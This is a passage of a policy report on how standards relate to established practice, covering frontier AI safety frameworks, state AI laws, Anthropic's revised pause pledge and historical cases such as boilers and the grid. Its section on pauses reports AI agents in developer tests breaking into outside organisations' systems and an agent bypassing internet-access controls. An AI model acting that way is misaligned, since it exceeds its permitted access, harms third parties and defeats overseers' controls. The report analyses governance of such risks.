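The EU AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A code of practice takes the place of harmonised standards for these models. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers only developers of the most powerful models, who must write a framework, assess each model against it, and report serious incidents to the Commission within days. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused,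 and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

### Three state laws on one model

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a milder successor. It took effect in January 2026. The legislature acknowledged that the law drew on industry practice. Its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state that the major developers had already established frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

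SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A cluster of 30,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 96 days. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a framework. It must cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds, protects unreleased weights from theft, and manages risks from models it uses internally. The law aims to prevent catastrophes, defined as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The company decides what its framework requires, but if it doesn't follow the framework, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, or about 18 hours of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

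New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025), that version would have barred a company from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended act in March 2026. It replaced much of the text with California's and dropped the bar on deployment. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier size, so that a first violation now costs at most $1 million and a repeat violation at most $3 million.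 The amended act applies from January 2027.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's ten topics almost word for word and adds a yearly audit by an outside body. Companies do not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until January 2028, because legislators delayed the date by a year. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, they also clarified the auditor's qualifications and the protection of company secrets to meet concerns from Anthropic, Republican senators and others.

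*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer would gain little from writing a different framework for each state, so the laws have much the same effect as a national rule.

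### What companies did first, and what the laws added

| Practice | Did leading developers do it first? | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, about a dozen had | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Set thresholds and safeguards | Yes, each chose its own | Developer chooses | Developer chooses | Developer chooses |
| Publish a report on each new model | Yes, with varying contents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
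| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Not routinely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical incidents to the state | Partly. Some had their own procedures | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Protect whistleblowers | Partly. Some had reporting channels | Yes | No | Yes |
| File ownership and contact details | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hire an outside auditor of compliance every year | Rarely. Anthropic had promised a similar review | No | No | From 2028 |
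| Hold back a model if safeguards fall short | Several had promised to | No | No | No |

The framework and the model reports were already existing practice when the laws made them compulsory and set their minimum contents. *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid* (Gupta, 2024) describes how unevenly companies followed such practices when they were voluntary. Meta, for example, disclosed the data it had used to train its first Llama model but not its second.

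Reporting incidents to a state authority was mostly new. A developer that discovers a critical incident must tell New York and Illinois within three days and California within 15. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

California's new whistleblower rules forbid companies from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. The protection covers only employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on their response to anyone who reports through it.

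Illinois added the most demanding requirement, an independent audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

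The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is strict enough. For example, a company's framework could promise a hacking test before each release but set the threshold so high that no model will reach it for years. If the company runs the test every time, it can pass the audit. The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have these for company books, but nobody has yet agreed on comparable standards for the safety of frontier models. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, much as steamboat owners paid their inspectors under the act of 1838, although Illinois has stronger safeguards against a bribed or careless inspection.

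None of the three laws requires a company to hold back a dangerous model, although of the promises in the frameworks, this was the one most likely to cost a company money. New York's legislature voted for a similar requirement but later dropped it. The grid engineers also dropped the standards they could not finish, but unlike New York, they set a date for replacements.

### Anthropic removes its pledge to pause

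On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, which removed its original pledge to pause. Firstpost reported that the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of Anthropic's own safety goals, and rules for publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them.

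A serious argument for the change is that if one company stops and its competitors don't, the most capable models still get built, by firms that may be less careful, and the company that stopped has less influence over how. But Anthropic already faced competition when it made the pledge in 2023, and a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business. In the debate under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

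A law could have solved the competition problem by binding every company equally. California's had been in force for eight weeks, but it lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days, so a promise is legally binding only until the company removes it. Because breaking a promise can lead to a penalty, the law also gives companies a reason to promise less. There is no evidence that Anthropic acted for this reason.

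Unlike boiler makers, AI developers rewrite their specifications every few weeks. The changelog in the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's policy lists nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes made the policy stricter. For instance, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company in the public interest, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

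### Whether frameworks changed decisions

There is some evidence that the frameworks changed what companies did. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stronger filters because it could not rule out that the model had reached one of the company's thresholds for help with weapons. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model had reached "Critical", the highest level for hacking in its own framework. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet tighter controls. These decisions slowed the companies down and cost them money. But in both cases the developer ran the assessment and chose the response, and outsiders can't tell how often a company has moved a threshold or interpreted an unclear result in its own favour.

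By August 2026 OpenAI also had a more immediate reason to be cautious. It acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that in July, AI agents it was testing had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

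OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios (August 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September, Press Trust of India reported a broader pause at OpenAI after another agent bypassed controls on its internet access.

The pauses show that developers will stop work when something goes visibly wrong. They are weaker evidence that the frameworks are effective, because accidents, rather than test scores, triggered most of the pauses. The frameworks also failed to prevent those accidents. Most of their thresholds govern how a company protects or releases a model after testing it, and these agents got out during the tests.

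### Existing practice, but not yet credible

By the definitions used for the other cases, frontier safety frameworks were existing practice when California acted. About a dozen companies had published one, and several used theirs when deciding how to release a model. But the practice was not credible, because it had no record of results that an outsider could check.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with established risk management standards, including ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, and ISO 14971, which covers medical devices. It found that the frameworks often leave basic matters implicit, such as what counts as a risk, why a threshold is set where it is, and how a test result relates to the likelihood and severity of harm.

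The last of these gaps is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the model that solved 40 of 100 hacking problems goes on sale because the threshold is 50. A medical device maker following ISO 14971 would have to estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. If 10,000 people a year tried to use the model for an attack, and it raised each person's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from one a year to ten. Nobody can work out the number of attackers or the change in their chances from the score of 40.

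Developers could fairly reply that no one has good figures for such rare events, and that an invented probability may be worse than a plain threshold. Ziosi and colleagues allow either a quantitative or a qualitative approach, but they want companies to explain their choice and assess the risk that remains after safeguards.

The comparison also found weaknesses in the standards. They are often abstract, their drafters did not have frontier models in mind, and committees revise them too slowly to keep up with frontier AI. The frameworks cover some topics that general risk standards rarely mention, such as outside testing and procedures for reporting serious incidents. Several of the researchers work for organisations that write or promote standards, which may bias them in the standards' favour. They also studied the 2025 versions of the frameworks, and Anthropic has since changed its framework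 a great deal.

### Two years from policy to law

The main argument for legislating on practice this immature is speed. SB 53 became law two years and ten days after Anthropic published its first safety policy, while Massachusetts passed its boiler law nineteen years after Hartford wrote its specifications. Legislators could move quickly because they only had to decide which questions every large developer must answer, not what a safe model was.

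The frameworks probably explain the law's content better than its timing, though. California's legislature had already passed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024, when only a few companies had a framework, so it was willing to act without much practice to copy. The frameworks gave it the basis for a version that the governor would sign.

Defenders can also argue that published frameworks make failures visible. This is true of Anthropic's pledge, because anyone could compare the old text with the new one, and the company had to defend the change in public. The argument is less convincing for the break-ins. The public first heard of the attack from the victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed it before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

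California's law might not have required a report either. An incident counts as critical if it causes catastrophic harm, or if stolen weights or a loss of control cause death or injury. It also counts if a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke this. A break-in that hurts nobody may meet none of these conditions. Any reports the companies did make to California are exempt from the state's public records law. The state's first anonymised summary of incidents is due from January 2027.

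The strongest argument for early law is that a full record of results is not worth waiting for, because it would include the disasters that frameworks are meant to prevent. Engineers learned about boilers from a series of disasters, and nobody wants to learn about AI that way. Developers can learn some of the same lessons from smaller failures, with much less harm, but only if companies have to report those failures and other developers can read what went wrong.

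### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of its models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also promised to prevent their models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, a problem that had come to light that summer.

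The accord's outside check is broader than the Illinois audit in one respect, because the evaluator is to assess whether the controls work as intended, while the Illinois audit mainly checks whether the company has complied with the law. But the accord's check is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, so the firms that sell the models will again write the first version of the rules. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* notes that the text allows for the measures to become law later.

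The accord was still voluntary in late October 2026, when Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) appeared. In June the president had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its report is due in early February 2027, eleven months before Illinois developers must hire their first auditors.

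## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In some of the nine cases the law came long after working practice, and in others the law came first. The table compares the cases on the four questions and gives the number of years between the first credible practice and a binding rule, where a case had both.

| Case | In use before | Who vouched | What the standard or law added | What happened next | Years from credible practice to binding rule | Type |
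|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory boilers | Hartford's specifications, 1888 | An insurer that paid for explosions | Legal force in 1907, a national text in 1915 | States came to share one code and one stamp | 19 | Ratifying |
| Network protocols | TCP/IP on research networks, trials of GSM, nothing for OSI | TCP/IP's users, GSM's rival developers | A US order to buy OSI, 1990 | TCP/IP and GSM spread, OSI did not | The OSI order came before any practice | Mixed |
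| Grid operation | Voluntary policies from 1968 | Neighbouring companies, blackout inquiries | Penalties, 2007 | No blackout as large as 2003 | 39 | Ratifying |
| Car exhaust and train control | Prototypes, and a partial system at Amtrak | California for some exhaust devices, Amtrak for its own system | A 90 per cent cut in pollutants, automatic braking | Both became routine, years late | The law came about 5 and 10 years before practice | Technology-forcing |
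| Factory robots | Fenced robots from 1961, unfenced arms from 2008 | German accident insurers | Limits on how hard a robot may hit | The limits entered the main standard in 2025 | The limits are in a voluntary standard | Mixed |
| Automated cars | Driverless taxis in a few cities | The companies, with some crash reports | Safety cases, audits, a careful-driver test | UN rule due in force in 2027 | About 6, but the practice is only partly credible | Mixed |
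| Machine learning in aircraft | Test flights | Regulators, one project at a time | A draft method for less critical functions | Standard and rules still in draft | No binding rule yet | Anticipatory |
| EU AI Act standards | Quality management, little on accuracy | Long use of quality systems, nobody comparable for accuracy | A duty to be "appropriately" accurate | One standard cited, duties postponed | The law came first | Anticipatory |
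| Frontier AI frameworks | About a dozen company policies | The companies themselves | Publication, incident reports, later audits | Companies keep rewriting them | 2 from the first policy, but no credible practice | Ratifying |

Credible practice came long before the law in only two cases, factory boilers and grid operation. The exhaust limits and GSM's radio link succeeded without that earlier practice.

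The starting dates involve some judgment. Counting from 1866, when Hartford began inspecting boilers, would give 41 years instead of 19. The recent gaps are short mainly because legislators acted without a credible record. Congress also acted quickly in 1893, when it required automatic couplers six years after the car builders adopted a common type.

Four explanations might account for the cases in which standards did follow practice.

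### Committees know what their members have done

Most members of standards committees are engineers who draw on what they have learned at work. Yates and Murphy, who study the history of standard-setting, trace this arrangement to the engineering societies of the late nineteenth century. If lack of knowledge is what slows committees down, we would expect them to write standards quickly for things their members do every day and slowly for everything else.

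In Europe, one committee finished its quality management standard before its accuracy standard. On the North American grid, engineers rewrote familiar operating rules far faster than they settled their cyber security rules.

A committee can learn from trials instead of waiting for years of ordinary business, as the GSM committee did with its radio trials and the German insurers did with their tests on volunteers. Committees with neither experience nor trials tend to borrow from a neighbouring field, as the writers of cybersecurity rules for physical equipment did when they cited controls designed for offices.

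### Consensus lets the losers hold out

A committee that works by consensus gives a partial veto to firms that would have to change their products. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010) treats this as bargaining. Suppose firms A and B each have a design for the same job. The adopted design is worth 10 to the firm that made it and 4 to the other, which has to rebuild its product. If they argue for another year, each loses 1 and has an even chance of winning, so each can expect (10 + 4) ÷ 2 − 1 = 6. B would therefore rather keep arguing than accept A's design now and get 4.

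A could offer B a concession, such as a cheap patent licence. If the licence costs A 3 and is worth 3 to B, both end up with 7 and they settle. But if every concession costs A two and a half times what it is worth to B, giving B the 2 it needs would cost A 5. A would be left with 5 and would rather keep arguing. They would then lose a year, although settling is worth 14 to them together and waiting only 12. In Simcoe's model the designs also improve with time, so some delay is useful, but it becomes excessive when winning matters to the firms and concessions are costly.

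Simcoe tested this on the IETF, the Internet's standards body, using drafts from 1993 to 2003. The private sector's share of participants rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80 per cent by 2001. He estimated each working group's commercial share from the email addresses on its mailing list. For comparison, he used documents that the IETF publishes without endorsing as standards. These go through the same review, but firms have little reason to block them.

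For each extra percentage point of commercial participants, standards took 7.8 days longer relative to the unendorsed documents. A rise of 30 points would therefore add nearly eight months to a process that took 774 days on average. Part of this gap arose because the unendorsed documents came out sooner in the more commercial groups. Among standards alone, the effect was 4.2 days a point, or about four months for the same rise, which is a safer estimate of how much the work slowed. Email addresses are a rough measure of how much money is at stake, but the effect also appeared when Simcoe compared documents from the same working group.

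This result complicates the claim that standards follow practice. Firms with products bring practice to a committee, but committees with more of these firms took longer to agree. The effect was largest in the working groups on applications and data transport, where companies were launching new products. Agreement was probably slower because rival firms bring competing practices, and the committee has to choose between them to set a compatibility standard. The grid companies already shared a single set of policies, so none of them had much to lose from a common standard. Simcoe suggests that the Internet succeeded partly because many of its core protocols were settled before companies had much at stake.

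### Firms have already paid for what they do

A firm that has bought equipment and trained its staff has a reason to resist change even if it has no seat on the committee. The OSI case helps to distinguish this resistance from a veto in committee, which can explain why a standard comes out late but not why people ignore it once it is published. The OSI committees argued for years but did publish their standards, which failed afterwards, when computing managers who already ran TCP/IP saw no reason to switch.

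Past investment can lead a firm to support a new practice instead of the old one. General Motors argued for converters once it had invested in them. A rule that induces one large firm to invest can win that firm's support, because the firm then wants its competitors to bear the same cost.

### Inspectors need something to check

It is much easier for an inspector to fail a boiler for leaking at one and a half times its working pressure than to fail a company for not being careful enough. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* proposes testing AI rules by whether a regulator can judge a company's compliance against something other than the company's own choices. Its main example of what happens when this is not possible is the Dutch tax authority, which used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. No published standard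 set an acceptable error rate, so nothing outside the agency forced a correction before the harm had built up.

Established practice often provides a way to check compliance, because people who have done a job for years know what can go wrong and how to measure it. But the EPA wrote its exhaust test before any car could pass it. The need for a check therefore better explains which rules can be enforced than why standards follow practice.

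Lack of knowledge seems to explain the most about how committees draft standards, because it is consistent with differences within a single committee. The veto mainly explains delay, and the money firms have already spent explains what they do with the finished text.

### Forgotten failures and hindsight

The record is biased because people remember the standards that survived. Engineers still use TCP/IP, but hardly anyone remembers the framework for data dictionaries. Simcoe's data give a rough idea of how many proposals disappear. IETF working groups received 3,521 drafts between 1993 and 2003 and published fewer than half of them. Many of the unpublished drafts were probably rival proposals for the same job, so their share is not the share of standards that failed.

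The nine cases include failures, such as OSI and the Evans guard, but only failures that somebody thought worth writing about. This could bias the comparison either way. Leaving out forgotten anticipatory standards would make writing a standard early look safer than it is, and leaving out forgotten standards like ECMA-234, which recorded an established practice and found no users, would do the same for ratifying existing practice. A fairer test would take every standard that one committee began in a given decade and record whether anyone already followed the practice and whether anyone used the standard ten years later.

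A related objection is that people judge a practice "credible" only after it has succeeded. This report's definition mostly avoids this problem because it depends on what outsiders could check at the time. Hartford's methods met the definition in 1888, despite the later explosion at Brockton, and the Evans guard did not meet it in 1852. Hindsight can still affect how we judge borderline cases, such as whether the grid's policies were credible when nobody routinely reported who broke them.

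### Incumbents and weak practice

If a committee writes down what its members already do, established firms can turn their own habits into obligations for everyone else. The ASME boiler committee, which included manufacturers but no operators, ran this risk. Outsiders who do take part may have little to bargain with. At the IETF, standards with academic or non-profit authors took roughly three to six months longer, after allowing for ordinary delay. Simcoe suggests that these authors found it harder to offer concessions, though the estimate was not statistically significant when he compared documents within the same group.

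Incumbents can also gain influence when nobody writes a standard. Just Security argues that when official standards are late, the paperwork a company writes to justify its own system comes to define what the law means in practice. American employers face a similar gap with hiring software. The federal guidelines on fair selection tests date from 1978 and were written with paper-and-pencil tests in mind, so companies decide for themselves how the guidelines apply to machine learning.

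The best protection in the older cases was an outsider with money at stake, such as Hartford or the German insurers. Outside checkers can be less independent than that, but they need access to the results, which frontier AI companies still largely control.

Existing practice can also be too weak for the hazard, even if no firm has manipulated it. In 1970, carmakers normally sold cars that polluted the air, and a standard recording that practice would have done nothing to reduce pollution. Ratifying existing practice can hold the worst firms to the level of the best, which helps when some firms already handle the hazard well, as with boilers. When no firm does, somebody has to require better results than current practice achieves.

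### Lock-in and the timing dilemma

An early choice can be hard to reverse. Typists learn the QWERTY keyboard because offices have it, and offices buy it because typists know it. Anyone who switches alone loses by it, even if everybody would gain from switching together. Economists call this lock-in. Some doubt that it often does serious harm, because somebody should be able to organise any change that would more than pay for itself. One reply is that organising thousands of strangers is itself expensive, and a better choice at the start might have avoided that cost.

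Laws can also become locked in. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* that lawmakers who copy existing AI rules make things simpler for companies but also entrench those rules. For example, now that Illinois has copied California's ten topics, a mistake in the list is harder to correct.

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive. He advised preferring choices that are easy to correct, since nobody can reliably predict which ones will be wrong.

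The economist Paul David notes in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness* that governments may delay standards for technologies that must work together so that firms keep experimenting. The delay can slow adoption. It also does not keep the choice open, because the market may settle on a standard by itself, possibly a poor one. Anyone who wants to wait for practice therefore has to compare an early official standard with whatever the largest firms will have established by the time the committee is ready.

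Simcoe's findings imply that the dilemma is worse for compatibility standards. A committee that waits learns more, but its members have also invested more in rival products by then, so agreement takes longer. This was mostly not a problem for boilers, which do not have to match one another.

A performance requirement weakens the dilemma because it leaves the design open. Congress limited exhaust emissions, so engineers could move from early catalytic converters to three-way ones without a change in the law. But a performance requirement needs a test, and people may not yet know how to measure the harm.

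### Who should set standards for AI

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that private standards bodies are the wrong place to settle most questions about AI. One reason is that the committees have produced management procedures instead of technical detail. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, tells a company to set objectives such as fairness but lets the company define them. The other is that many of these choices are political. Citizens disagree about which measure of bias a hiring system should satisfy, and most of the engineers on the committees work for companies that will use the standard. The public also has trouble getting access to the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that ISO had published by summer 2022, under a licence that forbade sharing them.

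They contrast AI with steam boilers, where they think democratic oversight was unnecessary because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. People did agree on that aim, but they fought for decades over who should pay for safety and who should bear the blame, and steamboat owners got Congress to remove the clause that presumed owners were negligent. Even an apparently technical standard involves a choice about how much risk to accept for how much money, which strengthens their case for having elected governments set the aims.

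Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license private regulators. A government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license firms that could show their methods achieve it. Each AI company would have to buy services from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and a government could suspend the licence of one that missed the required results. Hadfield and Clark expect investors to finance better testing methods than a government would develop itself. Different countries could license the same regulator, so a company could sell in several markets without their governments agreeing on a common rule.

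They acknowledge that there may be too few AI developers to support competing regulators, and that a regulator that needs customers may be lenient with them. They cite as warnings the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX, where the government spent too little on supervision. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies such a regulator would supervise.

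The boiler cases suggest when such regulators might do well. Owners paid both the steamboat inspectors of 1838 and Hartford, but only Hartford lost money when a boiler burst. A licensed regulator would fear losing its licence, so its diligence would depend on how well the government could measure results. This is feasible for car accidents, but Hadfield and Clark's main worked example is the risk that AI helps someone make a biological weapon, where nobody can wait for enough accidents to measure a rate. A panel of experts would have to judge whether a regulator's tests justified "high confidence", with no better record to rely on than a standards committee has.

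Others want public bodies to do more of the work themselves. Just Security recommends that lawyers and engineers draft each legal provision together, so that regulators have something definite to enforce. It cites Canada's failed AI bill as an example of what happens otherwise. Critics said they could not judge the bill because a ministry would define its important terms later. The bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued, as Faveri and colleagues note, so the criticism was not the immediate cause of its failure.

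China's standards body has already turned the government's rules on generative AI into numerical requirements. According to Hadfield and Clark, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. Officials can check these figures easily, but companies assemble the question banks themselves, so a careless company could write easy questions. It is also not known how the requirements affect the quality of the models.

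Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can invent methods of regulation. The EPA is a partial counterexample, since it issued the exhaust limits and the test for them within about a year of the law. But chemists already knew how to measure the gases, and AI regulators often lack an established way to measure what they regulate.

### When rules ahead of practice have worked

Seven of the rules in these cases came before general practice, and their results differed widely.

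| Rule | Was there a working design? | Could people test the result? | Could one firm act alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust: hydrocarbons | Yes, from independent firms | Yes | Yes | Met, five years late |
| Exhaust: nitrogen oxides | Barely | Yes | Yes | Met, eighteen years late |
| Automatic couplers | Yes, on passenger trains | Yes | No, but the industry had agreed on a type | Met, about two and a half years late |
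| Train control | On part of one railway's lines | Yes, but braking varied by train | No, and the industry had no common system | Met, five years late |
| GSM | Prototypes, compared in trials | Yes | No, but operators had agreed to build it | First network opened on schedule |
| US order to buy OSI | Few products | Poorly | No | Withdrawn after less than five years |
| Evans guard | Yes, but engineers disputed it | Not at the pressures boats used | Yes | Abandoned within about ten years |

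The rules that lasted all had a result that people could test. Both abandoned rules lacked adequate tests at the start, so their supporters could not settle arguments about whether the product worked. A working design mattered mostly for speed, and agreeing on a common design helped where firms depended on one another. A larger sample might overturn these patterns, because they come from only seven rules and the conditions were chosen after the results were known.

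Governments also had to allow more time without abandoning their requirements. All three American laws missed their original deadlines, but Congress and the agencies usually moved the date and kept the requirement. The exception was the nitrogen oxide limit, which Congress loosened for years. Intermediate steps, like those in the railways' 2015 extension, help a regulator distinguish a firm that is struggling to comply from one that is waiting for the rule to be dropped.

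Early failures also have to be tolerable, as they were with catalytic converters but not with airbags. If a faulty device can injure people, trials have to find the dangerous faults before the rule brings it into public use.
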